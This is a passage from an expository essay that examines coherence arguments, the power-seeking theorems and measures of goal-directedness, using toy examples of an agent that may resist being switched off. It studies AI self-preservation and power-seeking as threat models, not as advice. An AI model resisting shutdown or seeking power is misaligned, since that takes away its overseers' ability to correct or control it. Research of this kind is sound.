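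Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Shah's essay, agreed that coherence theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever meant that they did. Kosoy read his argument as assuming something about the agent from the start and drawing conclusions about agents of that kind. Kosoy also thought it would be a mistake to give up studying strongly goal-directed agents, since they are a simpler special case that we need to understand less goal-directed ones, much as we need atoms to understand molecules.

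Kosoy's review and the discussion after it also give a reason to expect machines with goals. An AI system could learn to produce good plans by imitating people instead of having its own machinery for planning. Kosoy expected such systems to be too costly to compete with machines that plan for themselves. Shah answered that people will certainly want AI systems that can find actions with good long-term consequences, but that the systems needn't carry out those actions on their own. This disagreement is about engineering and economics, so a theorem can't settle it.

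Yudkowsky later replied under Shah's post that Shah had missed how the argument works. He gave a version of the fruit cycle in which a trader extracts three cents, then turned to reinforcement learning, which adjusts an AI system so that it earns higher scores. If the scores depend on later outcomes, Yudkowsky argued, training will penalise strategies that go round in circles. Natural selection does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they ranked what they want. An animal could in theory have wanted to go round in circles, but that possibility doesn't answer the argument.

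This is a good explanation of why we rarely meet agents like the fruit agent. Suppose a training program scores an agent by the value of its fruit plus the number of pennies it has left. After three rounds, an agent that accepts every swap has an apple and no pennies. An agent that ranks the fruits consistently stops after at most two swaps and keeps at least seven pennies. If all the fruits score about the same, training will favour the consistent agent.

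But the explanation depends on what the program scores. If it didn't count pennies, the agent that accepted every swap would do just as well. One critic of Yudkowsky made this point by dividing the argument in two. Part 1 is that the agent cares about outcomes, for a reason we still have to supply. Part 2 is that, if so, a very competent agent will behave in the worrying ways that people associate with utility maximisers. The critic accepted that training could supply the missing reason, particularly when developers reward a system for answers that a computer can check. But he complained that Part 1 still needs an argument, and that coherence arguments belong to Part 2.

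Others in the exchange thought this was unfair, because people use "coherence arguments" for a broad family of arguments that often includes the effects of training. This is mainly a dispute about a label, and we need different evidence for each part even if one name covers both. To assess Part 1, we have to know how developers will train their systems and what the systems will learn, whereas Part 2 is closer to decision theory.

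The critic illustrated the difference with a class of teenagers trading in a pretend stock market. They don't care how much pretend money they end up with, and only want the prices to be numbers they find funny. They will leave plenty of easy profits untaken, so anyone who predicted the prices by assuming the students were maximising their money would be wrong. The reply was that students who trade like this will soon run out of money, after which more consistent traders will dominate the market.

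That is probably true of the market, but it doesn't mean the students made a mistake. They got odd numbers, which the market removed because only traders who still have money stay in it. Similarly, training can select for agents that are good at getting a certain result without our knowing whether they care about that result, the steps that led to it, or both.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives a similar reason to expect utility maximisers. It states the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem for a set of outcomes that may be complete histories, then suggests that competition may select against agents that end up poorer by trading in a cycle. Reinforcement learning is a further reason, since it lets developers write an explicit objective into training.

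Levine cautions in a footnote that an agent trained to earn a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its own utility function, especially if it later meets situations that differ from those in training. So we can't infer what an agent will care about from the score its developers used. As Levine says, a theory that predicted this from the training process would be an important advance, but we don't have one yet.

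### How much would an AI lose by being exploitable?

Even if an agent cares about outcomes, it may not be worth its while to become perfectly coherent. Bales, whose version of the argument for utility-maximising machines we met earlier, rejects it partly for this reason. He points out that successful organisations can have circular preferences. Suppose a company's board decides by majority vote and its three members rank three plans as follows:

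| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

Alice and Carol prefer X to Y, Alice and Bob prefer Y to Z, and Bob and Carol prefer Z to X. A majority of the board therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Many companies still let their boards vote despite fierce competition, presumably because rivals rarely get a chance to exploit such cycles, or because voting has other benefits.

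Coherence also doesn't protect an agent from fraud, threats or somebody with better information, which are the ways most people lose money to others. A developer with limited resources might do better to teach a machine about finance than to remove the last cycles from its preferences. If the machine distinguishes very many possible states of the world, exact expected utility calculations would also take any computer far too long, although the machine could use approximations.

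Bales adds that a machine with circular preferences might not want to build a coherent successor. The fruit agent prefers a quince to an apple. If it built a successor that ranked apples above pears and pears above quinces, the successor would pay to swap a quince for an apple, which the fruit agent would consider a waste of money.

The first step of the argument also has a gap. Coherence arguments need to show that an agent loses something by violating each axiom, and Bales notes that nobody has shown this for continuity. An agent might prefer fresh tea to coffee and coffee to death, but accept no risk of death, however small, to get tea instead of coffee. It would pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the same to avoid a risk a million times smaller. The penny does buy a lower chance of dying, so paying it isn't a guaranteed loss, even if the price may seem excessive.

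Thornley (2023) makes a broader complaint in *There are no coherence theorems*. He says there is no theorem showing that an agent is liable to follow a worse strategy than one it could have followed unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility, though writers on AI safety often refer to such theorems. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, assumes its axioms and doesn't establish what happens to an agent that violates them. Showing that a violation leads to a loss requires a separate argument about trades, with its own assumptions.

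An agent can violate completeness without trading its way to a loss. Suppose it prefers an apple and a penny to an apple alone, but can't compare a pear with either. It might swap the apple and the penny for a pear, and then the pear for an apple, which leaves it a penny short. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything it likes less than that. It can follow this rule without ever deciding how pears compare with apples.

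Some critics of Thornley found his title misleading, because there are real theorems about coherent agents, and thought it reasonable to expect capable machines to have complete preferences. Bales also suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how a machine behaves. An agent that always follows the rule about apples and pears may look from outside as if it had a complete ranking that depends on its past. We could then still represent it as a utility maximiser, but only by including history in the domain of its utility function again.

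### Predictions once the premise is stated

Suppose we have independent evidence that a machine cares about fruit and pennies, wants more of both, and doesn't mind how it gets them. It often meets traders, and its developers check its accounts and retrain it when it wastes money. We can then predict that it will eventually refuse at least one of the three swaps. The twitching robot is no longer a counterexample, because it doesn't care about fruit or pennies.

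This prediction is useful but modest, because we can't tell which swap the machine will refuse without learning more about its preferences. It may still have circular preferences about things that no trader has offered it and no developer has checked. Bales similarly concludes that the risk of exploitation may push advanced AI in general towards behaving more like an expected utility maximiser, especially in situations it meets often, but that we don't know how far.

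We also can't infer from the machine's consistency that it is dangerous. It might want only one apple and ten pennies, and stop trading once it had them. Another machine with equally consistent preferences might want every apple in the world. The trader wouldn't learn what either machine wants, or how much of it, from failing to cheat them.

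## An agent that can be switched off

Some writers think we can predict that a very capable machine will try to stop people switching it off, even if we don't know its goal. A machine can't collect apples or prove theorems once it is off, so either goal would give it a reason to stay on. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. But whether the prediction follows from the fact that a machine maximises utility depends on the domain of its utility function.

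### Three buttons

Suppose an agent first chooses whether to switch off or stay on, and then presses a red, green or blue button. If it stayed on, a light of that colour comes on and never goes out. If it switched off, its arm still presses a button, but nothing happens.

| The agent chooses | It presses | End state |
|---|---|---|
| off | red | off |
| off | green | off |
| off | blue | off |
| on | red | red light |
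| on | green | green light |
| on | blue | blue light |

We know the agent maximises a utility function but not which one, so we draw one at random. We give each outcome a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely and each draw independent of the others.

If the outcomes are end states, there are four of them, and each is equally likely to get the highest number. The agent has to stay on to reach three of the four, so staying on is best with probability 3/4.

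If the outcomes are sequences of actions, there are six, and three of them begin with switching off. Staying on is now best with probability 1/2. Such an agent may, for example, care most about pressing the green button while switched off.

We get the same fractions from indicator functions, which give a 1 to a single end state or action sequence and a 0 to the rest. Three of the four indicator functions over end states make it best to stay on, compared with three of the six over action sequences. The agent is a utility maximiser in either case, but only a utility function over end states gives us a reason to expect it to stay on.

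The 3/4 also depends on the agent choosing the button. If a machine picked the button at random, the expected utility of staying on would be the average utility of the three lights, which is equally likely to be above or below the utility of being off.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function R gives every state a number, and the agent collects the reward of each state it visits. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximises expected discounted reward.

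They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that an agent can expect to collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward, and the fraction turns a total into an amount per step. If we draw rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, the state "off" has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The state "on", before the agent has pressed anything, has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (It is a coincidence of the uniform distribution that this equals the probability that staying on is best.)

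Their main results don't depend on a particular distribution over reward functions. They compare each reward function with its permutations, the functions we get by rearranging the same rewards among the states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with an alternative, if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the action as favour the alternative.

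The proof pairs each reward function on which the end state "off" is best with a second function, made by exchanging the rewards of "off" and the red light. On the second function, it is best to stay on. No two of the original functions are paired with the same second function, so functions on which switching off is best can't be in the majority.

Turner and colleagues proved two results that matter here:

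- **Keeping options open.** Suppose that after action a, an agent can do everything it could do after action b, except that different states are involved. Suppose also that no third action leads to any of those states. Then a is optimal for most reward functions compared with b, at every discount rate.
- **Avoiding dead ends.** Suppose that an agent maximises its average reward over an endless run and could settle in any of several states. For most reward functions, it won't settle in any particular one of them.

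Only the result about dead ends covers the agent with the buttons, because staying on involves an extra step before a light comes on. If the agent cared only about the next step, it would compare being off with being on and having no light yet, and it would be equally likely to prefer either. An agent that maximises its average reward ignores this extra step. Once it is off, it can never leave that state, so for most reward functions it won't enter it.

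Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen forever, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other situations. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions on the game's states, even though most of them have nothing to do with the usual score.

An action that leads to more power is not, by definition, more likely to be optimal. In one small environment, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly, the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3.

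The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent needn't be optimal. Its way of making decisions only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its target redirects its behaviour. For example, an agent might pick at random among the end states with a utility above 0.5. If only "off" is above 0.5, it switches off, but if we swap the utilities of "off" and the red light, it stays on. The same counting argument applies to this agent, although it settles for any outcome that is good enough. So maximisation isn't necessary for the tendency to stay on, and the agents with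 utilities over action sequences show that it isn't sufficient either.

### States, observations and actions

Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* used rewards on states to examine how likely an optimal agent is to avoid shutdown. In a 2021 post, *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, he changed the domain. His example is an agent that sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it starts by flipping one particular pixel, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees.

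We can show the effect with the buttons. Suppose the agent presses a button ten times instead of once, and each press changes the colour of the light. The last colour then stays on for ever.

| What utility is about | Outcomes if off | Outcomes if on | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Everything the agent sees | 1 | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 59,049/59,050 |
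| Everything it does and sees | 59,049 | 59,049 | 1/2 |

Turner's general result covers utility functions over observation histories. If switching off leads to one history and staying on leads to n, then for every such function, at least n/(n + 1) of its permutations make staying on at least as good as switching off. The tendency to favour staying on is weaker for rewards on states, because there are far fewer final states than histories.

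When utility depends on actions as well as observations, the tendency disappears. In a deterministic world, the same number of histories follow each first action, so we can pair every function that favours staying on with one that favours switching off. Turner expects a similar result in a world with chance, but hasn't proved it. He compares optimal behaviour for such utility functions to random twitching, which is how Shah's robot behaves. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he noted that humanity trivially maximises an indicator function on the history of the universe.

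As with the shopper, an observer who knows that a machine's utility is about "states of the world" still has to decide which differences count before she can predict anything. Suppose that each press leaves a fingerprint. In the original example, "off with a fingerprint on the green button" is then a different end state from "off with a fingerprint on the red button", so there are six end states again and the probability goes back to 1/2. Turner makes a similar point about agents that observe everything in a world where no two sequences of actions lead to the same state.

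Turner has since become much more critical of this work. In May 2023 he added a note to the 2021 post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His reasons were that real systems don't follow optimal policies and that, as Levine also cautioned, the reward developers use in training needn't become the system's goal.

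Turner also conceded a point to Richard Ngo, who had told him that the optimal policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex and that studying it is misguided. But Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to a utility function that an agent uses in its own planning. On this view, the theorems are about utility maximisers in the mechanistic sense, and they don't apply to a system just because it was trained with rewards.

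### Goals drawn at random

Nobody chooses an AI system's goals by shuffling the numbers assigned to end states. Turner and colleagues accepted that some permutations may be much more likely than others, and that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they argued that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026) illustrates the objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a function that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most permutations favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, a machine that wants to switch off may have been trained to want this, and then it doesn't matter how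 many permutations of its values favour staying on.

Thorstad also imagines replacing "off" with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave once it enters. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the agent could settle in any of ten Dreamland states, and there are still three lights, it will enter Dreamland with probability 10/13. Defenders of the theorems could accept this result, but then the danger would be easy to fix. They could instead argue that a sensible agent would value all ten states about equally, but then they can't treat the utilities as independent draws.

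I think defenders should take the second option, but the same reasoning applies to the lights. If the agent doesn't care about colour, the three lights count as one outcome, and the probability that staying on is best falls to 1/2. So the counting argument works only if the outcomes differ in ways the agent cares about.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random, and finds that surprisingly little follows. Gallow's agent, Sia, has a desire function that assigns a number to each way the world could be. Each number is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around its expected value, and that expected value is the same for every world. In any one-off choice, Sia is then as likely to prefer option A to option B as B to A.

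With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. If the draws are normally distributed, our uncertainty about an option's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This is 1 for an option that is certain to lead to one world, and 1/2 for an option that is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds. The more predictable option is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. The bias could count against survival, since a powerful new machine may make the future harder to predict by staying on.

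When an agent makes a series of choices, Gallow finds a bias towards keeping its present desires and another towards having more choices later. The bias towards later choices fits the 3/4 in our example, but Gallow argues that it isn't the same as a bias towards survival, resources or power. He also argues that together these biases support predictions of catastrophe only weakly. An early action that leaves more choices open belongs to more plans, but it may also leave more to chance, and Gallow has said it is hard to know which effect will be larger. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the bias towards keeping one's desires in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

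Gallow and Thorstad both add that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but not enough to be worth the effort of becoming one. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it. In our example, staying on took no effort. Suppose instead that the agent has to fight off whoever is holding the switch, and that this lowers the value of staying on by 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. The probability that staying on is best then falls from 75% to about 50%.

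Gallow asks people who dislike random sampling which distribution they would use instead, which is a fair question for both sides. Thorstad shows that we shouldn't treat all permutations as equally likely, but it doesn't follow that training produces safe goals. One could instead give more weight to simpler utility functions. A reader of Turner's post argued that similar results would still hold in that case, but later withdrew the argument. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but may not help us much with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing more about its goals.

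### Which utility functions constrain behaviour?

A 2019 post on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work, approached the problem without assigning probabilities to utility functions. It asked what a class of utility functions must be like for the claim that an agent maximises one of them to constrain the agent's behaviour. It noted that the claim rules out no behaviour if utility can vary freely with even one extra variable, as we saw with the shopper's dates.

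One proposal is that a class of utility functions can constrain an agent's behaviour only if, for every function in the class, the available actions change how much utility the agent can expect to attain. For example, burning a banknote lowers the attainable utility on every function for which more money is better. A function that gives every outcome the same number fails this condition, because no action changes the utility the agent can expect.

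Whether a class of utility functions meets the condition also depends on the actions available to the agent. One of the author's examples is an agent that cares only about the denominator of its bank balance, written as a fraction in lowest terms. It likes 5/9 and 1/9 equally, and prefers both to 3/4. Knowing this would rarely help us predict what the agent buys, but would help if it could multiply its balance by various fractions.

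The author says the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the agent with the buttons shows why. For every function that gives a different number to each of the six action sequences, one of the two opening choices lowers the utility that the agent can still attain. That choice is switching off for half of these functions and staying on for the other half, so we can't predict which the agent will choose. Indicator functions also meet the condition, since any departure from the favoured history lowers the attainable utility from 1 to 0.

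We can rule out an action only if it lowers the attainable utility on every function in the class. Even if utility depends on end states, neither opening choice does this. But if we know that the agent prefers at least one of the lights to being off, switching off lowers the attainable utility on every remaining function. We can then predict that a maximiser will stay on, without assuming anything about random draws.

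### Finding out whether a system cares about outcomes

To predict that a utility maximiser will seek power, we therefore need evidence that its utility is about outcomes and that power would help it reach the outcomes it prefers. Coherence arguments don't provide this evidence, since the twitching robot is coherent too.

We could look for evidence of what an agent wants by changing which actions lead to which outcomes. Suppose the agent with the buttons has always stayed on and pressed the red button. It may want the red light, or it may just press the red button. We can swap the wires so that the green button turns on the red light, and let the agent find this out. If it switches to the green button, and keeps getting the red light after we rearrange the wires in other ways, we have good evidence that it wants the red light.

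We can also test why the agent stays on. Suppose we put the red light on a timer, so that it will come on even if the agent is switched off. An agent that stayed on only to get the red light would no longer have a reason to stay on. If the agent still resists being switched off, it must want something besides the light, which may be to stay on for its own sake.

Tests like these can reveal that developers were wrong about a system's goal. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Its behaviour in training had fitted both the goal of opening chests and the goal of collecting keys, and the reward didn't determine which one it learned.

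Evidence from inside the system would also help. A system probably has a utility function over outcomes in the mechanistic sense if it predicts and scores the results of its options, and researchers can redirect its behaviour by altering the scores.

We would also need to know how much the system would give up to stay on. An agent may keep itself running when it loses nothing by doing so, yet let people switch it off when the only way to stop them is to hurt somebody. To tell whether it is dangerous, we have to vary both the wiring and what the agent must give up to resist.

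## A thermostat and a maze-solver

An indicator function fits any agent, but its description is at least as long as a description of the agent's behaviour. This suggests that we should call a system a utility maximiser only if using a utility function shortens the description of its behaviour.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a similar idea about when to treat something as having goals. We take the physical stance towards a system when we predict it from its parts and the laws of physics, and the intentional stance when we predict it by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. Dennett held that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system to the extent that this helps us predict it.

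*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is easier to predict with physics, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A program that plays a board game well is easier to predict by assuming it wants to win, since a mechanical description may be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

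### Counting bits

We can make "more briefly" precise by counting bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a device reads the temperature on a scale of 1,024 values and turns a heater on or off. Its rule could be any table that assigns "on" or "off" to each reading, which takes one bit per reading, or 1,024 bits, to write down.

Most tables have no shorter description. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ tables and far fewer short descriptions, so any language we choose beforehand can shorten fewer than one in a thousand tables by more than 10 bits. *Goals and short descriptions*, a post that connects goal-directedness with brevity, also notes that most lookup tables are incompressible.

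The indicator function for this device has to contain the whole table, so it takes 1,024 bits plus a few lines of code, which is no shorter than the table itself.

A thermostat has a much simpler table, with "on" for every reading below some threshold and "off" for the rest. There are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible thresholds, so we can specify one with 10 bits. We could instead give the thermostat a utility function that is highest when the room is at the threshold temperature. But we would need the same 10 bits to specify this function, and we would also have to add that heaters warm rooms.

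So a short description isn't enough to make something a utility maximiser. As Shah pointed out, a policy that always chooses the same action has an extremely short description, but it isn't goal-directed.

The maze-solver is a program that solves mazes of 32 by 32 cells, which is also 1,024 in total. It has a map of each maze and, from any cell, follows a shortest route to the same goal cell, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. A list of its behaviour in one maze gives one of four moves for each of the 1,023 cells other than the goal. At 2 bits per move, the list takes 2,046 bits, and each new maze needs a new list.

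Alternatively, we can specify the goal cell in 10 bits and add a planner, a program that finds shortest routes. Say the planner takes 2,000 bits.

| Number of mazes | Bits for lists of moves | Bits for goal and planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,046 | 2,010 |
| 10 | 20,460 | 2,010 |
| 1,000 | 2,046,000 | 2,010 |

For one maze, a list of the program's moves is about as good a description as its goal and planner. For a thousand mazes, the goal and planner are about a thousandth as long as the lists of moves. The goal and planner also let us predict what the program will do in a maze we have never seen it solve, which we can't do from the lists.

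This seems to be the result we wanted, but it depends on using a list of moves as the direct description. We could instead use the maze-solver's own code, which might consist of a planner and a goal cell and so also take about 2,010 bits. More generally, we can turn any description based on a utility function into an ordinary program by adding a few lines that work out the best action and output it. If every program counts as a direct description, a description based on a utility function can never be much shorter than the shortest direct one. The requirement would then exclude the maze-solver along with the thermostat.

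### Agents and devices

One solution is to limit what counts as a direct description. Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation of a system's behaviour. If we explain it as a device, we give a rule from inputs to outputs, and if we explain it as an agent, we give a function that it optimises. Each possible rule and each possible goal has a weight, and we can use these weights to find the average probability of the observed behaviour among devices, M_d, and among agents, M_g. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives

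P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

This is also a comparison of description lengths, because if a theory gives some behaviour a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, we can use the theory to record that behaviour in about n bits.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. If it is an agent, it is trying to reach one of the balloons by the fastest route and sometimes makes mistakes. The table gives some of their results, converted to bits.

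| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds, so when the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the odds are nearly a thousand to one that it is an agent. It can count as an agent even when it takes almost twice as many steps as it needs, because a device would be unlikely to reach that balloon at all.

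With no theory, we could record each move in 2 bits. The circling triangle's moves would take 50 bits, so assuming that it wants a balloon is worse than assuming nothing. The random triangle's moves would take 200 bits, so neither theory helps. The method still gives a 92% probability that the random triangle is a device, because it allows only two options, device or agent.

The results also depend on which goals are allowed. The 44 bits for the triangle that switched balloons come from a model in which agents occasionally change their goals. If agents must keep the same goal, the figure rises to 133 bits, and the triangle is classified as a device. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall and was again classified as a device. Avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the experiment didn't test whether the triangle could be described as wanting to avoid them.

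The maze-solver's code causes trouble again if we let devices be any computable program. As Orseau and colleagues point out, these programs include an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device never adds much more than the interpreter's length to the description. They suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to run. But their set-up doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of the utility function. A different penalty would move the boundary between agents and devices.

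### A simple goal that is hard to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy, whose review of Shah's essay we met earlier, proposed comparing the utility function with the policies that do well by it. Kosoy's measure of complexity, C, combines the length of a program with the time and memory needed to prepare it and run it. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some utility function U and some beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

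C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g

Here D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs are from a very general starting point. Without this term, we could fit any policy by supposing that the agent believes something terrible will happen if it does anything else.

If we ignore the beliefs and the running time, the maze-solver's goal takes about 10 bits to describe. Any policy that reaches the goal as quickly in every maze has to do some planning, so it takes about 2,010 bits, and g is about 2,000. The thermostat's goal and policy each take about 10 bits, so g is close to 0. It is also close to 0 for an arbitrary table with its indicator function, because the function is as complex as the table.

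A utility function couldn't shorten the maze-solver's code because of the planner, but under this definition the planner shows that the goal is much simpler than anything that achieves it.

One reader objected that we can wrap any policy in a utility function with very little overhead, so no policy can be much more complex than its utility function. Kosoy answered that this is true of the utility function made by wrapping, but that some policies also maximise a far simpler one. Kosoy thinks even a small overhead is too large, and that it should be "substantially negative". This is also a good answer to the defenders of Dewey's construction, who thought it mattered that the wrapped program is hardly longer than the original.

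To calculate g, we would have to consider every utility function and then every policy that scores well on it. Kosoy listed the difficulty of this calculation as an open problem and conjectured that chance is unlikely to produce a policy with a high g.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a measure that we can calculate, at least for small problems. For a given utility function U, they consider every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve. For each level they find the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything about the agent except how well it does. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent does, and compare it with guessing at random:

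MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (log π_maxent(d | s) − log 1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The sum is over the agent's decisions. For each decision, s is what the agent observes, d is what it does and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over the agent's actual behaviour, and the maximum is over the policies π_maxent just described.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse assigns an 80% probability to it going towards the cheese. This model's average log score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72 bits. Random guessing scores −1 bit, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.28 bits. The mouse's MEG would be 1 bit if it always went to the cheese and 0 if it chose at random.

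A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, though they mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

If we don't know the utility function, we can take the highest score among a class of functions, such as all those that depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. The choice of class matters, as it did with the shopper, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the class contains every function of the agent's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting us leave the actions out of the utility function. They also prove that an agent scores 0 for any utility function whose value it can't affect, so the twitching robot scores 0 for the number of apples in a distant warehouse.

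They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind pushes it towards the edge. In one experiment they enlarged the goal and calculated scores for optimal agents. The scores below use natural logarithms.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
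| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal is larger, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming for it. The last column stays high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the actual reward does. So the function with the highest score needn't be the one the agent is optimising. The search can also miss the best function, as it did in the first row, where the actual reward scores higher than anything it found.

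A thermostat can score 1 bit of MEG per decision with respect to room temperature, the maximum with two options. It scores this high because MEG compares a goal with random guessing, and the goal predicts the thermostat perfectly. But the threshold rule also predicts it perfectly, so we would still need to compare the goal with a direct description.

MEG also depends on which situations an agent meets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves lead them to different places. *Discovering Agents*, as summarised by DeepMind (2022), defines agents differently, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The thermostat would go on cooling a cold room if we replaced its heater with a cooler, but the maze-solver would take another route if we blocked a corridor on its map.

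This is close to the test of rewiring the buttons, and it separates the thermostat from the maze-solver better than MEG does. MacDermott and colleagues object that the method in *Discovering Agents* requires somebody to label some variables as mechanisms, and that its result can change with the labels even when the system doesn't. But they suggest that applying MEG after a change such as rewiring the buttons might help distinguish real goals from ones that only happened to fit the behaviour.

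### Modelled as a maximiser, or best modelled as one

These methods support Fernandez's reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Fernandez agrees that we can model anything as an expected utility maximiser, but argues that if this is the best way for you to model a system, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you.

Fernandez imagines sending somebody a program that predicts the twitching robot. One program could print "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world and work out which movements maximise the robot's indicator function. The second program would be longer but would not predict any better. If the twitches followed a complicated pattern, both programs would have to include it, so the first would still be shorter.

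A model can also be best because it saves time. We could predict a chess program's moves by working through its code on paper, but it's usually quicker to ask what we would do if we wanted to win. Fernandez expects most systems we should model this way to seek computing power and try to survive, because we would if we had their goals.

Shah replied that this proves too much. The best model many of his relatives have of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to judging a model by how useful it is to a particular person, but a weaker one to judging it by program length, since the shortest program that predicts a laptop's behaviour doesn't depend on what Shah's relatives know.

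Another commenter said that a good definition should count mice as agents without implying that they are dangerous, and suggested that the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the system is. The maze-solver supports this. We can predict its behaviour very well from its goal, but it can only move around a maze, so it has no way to acquire computing power.

A different difficulty, raised by Richard Ngo, is that any simple utility function will eventually fail to fit an agent that sometimes acts at random. A very simple agent can therefore require an extremely complex utility function, and the longer we watch the agent, the more complex the function has to be.

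Suppose the maze-solver makes a random wrong move 10% of the time. Recording which moves are wrong and what it does instead takes about 0.63 bits per move on average. A utility function that fits 1,000 moves exactly would need about 630 bits for the mistakes alone, while describing the goal takes only 10 bits.

Ngo expected people to reply that the agent maximises a simple function except when it acts at random. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes in this way, and MacDermott and colleagues also allow for imperfect agents. We then need the 630 bits to describe the mistakes whichever theory we use. Without a theory, describing 1,000 moves takes 2,000 bits, so the goal still shortens the description by nearly 1,400 bits.

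In the discussion, someone suggested marking each random action with a note and letting the utility function refer to the notes. Ngo objected that we would need a different kind of note for every way an agent might choose its actions, such as following moral rules or picking in alphabetical order, and that it would be better to study those ways directly. I agree. An allowance for random mistakes is simple and applies to many agents, but an allowance designed for one agent would only move its program from the utility function into the notes.

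### Planners and rewards

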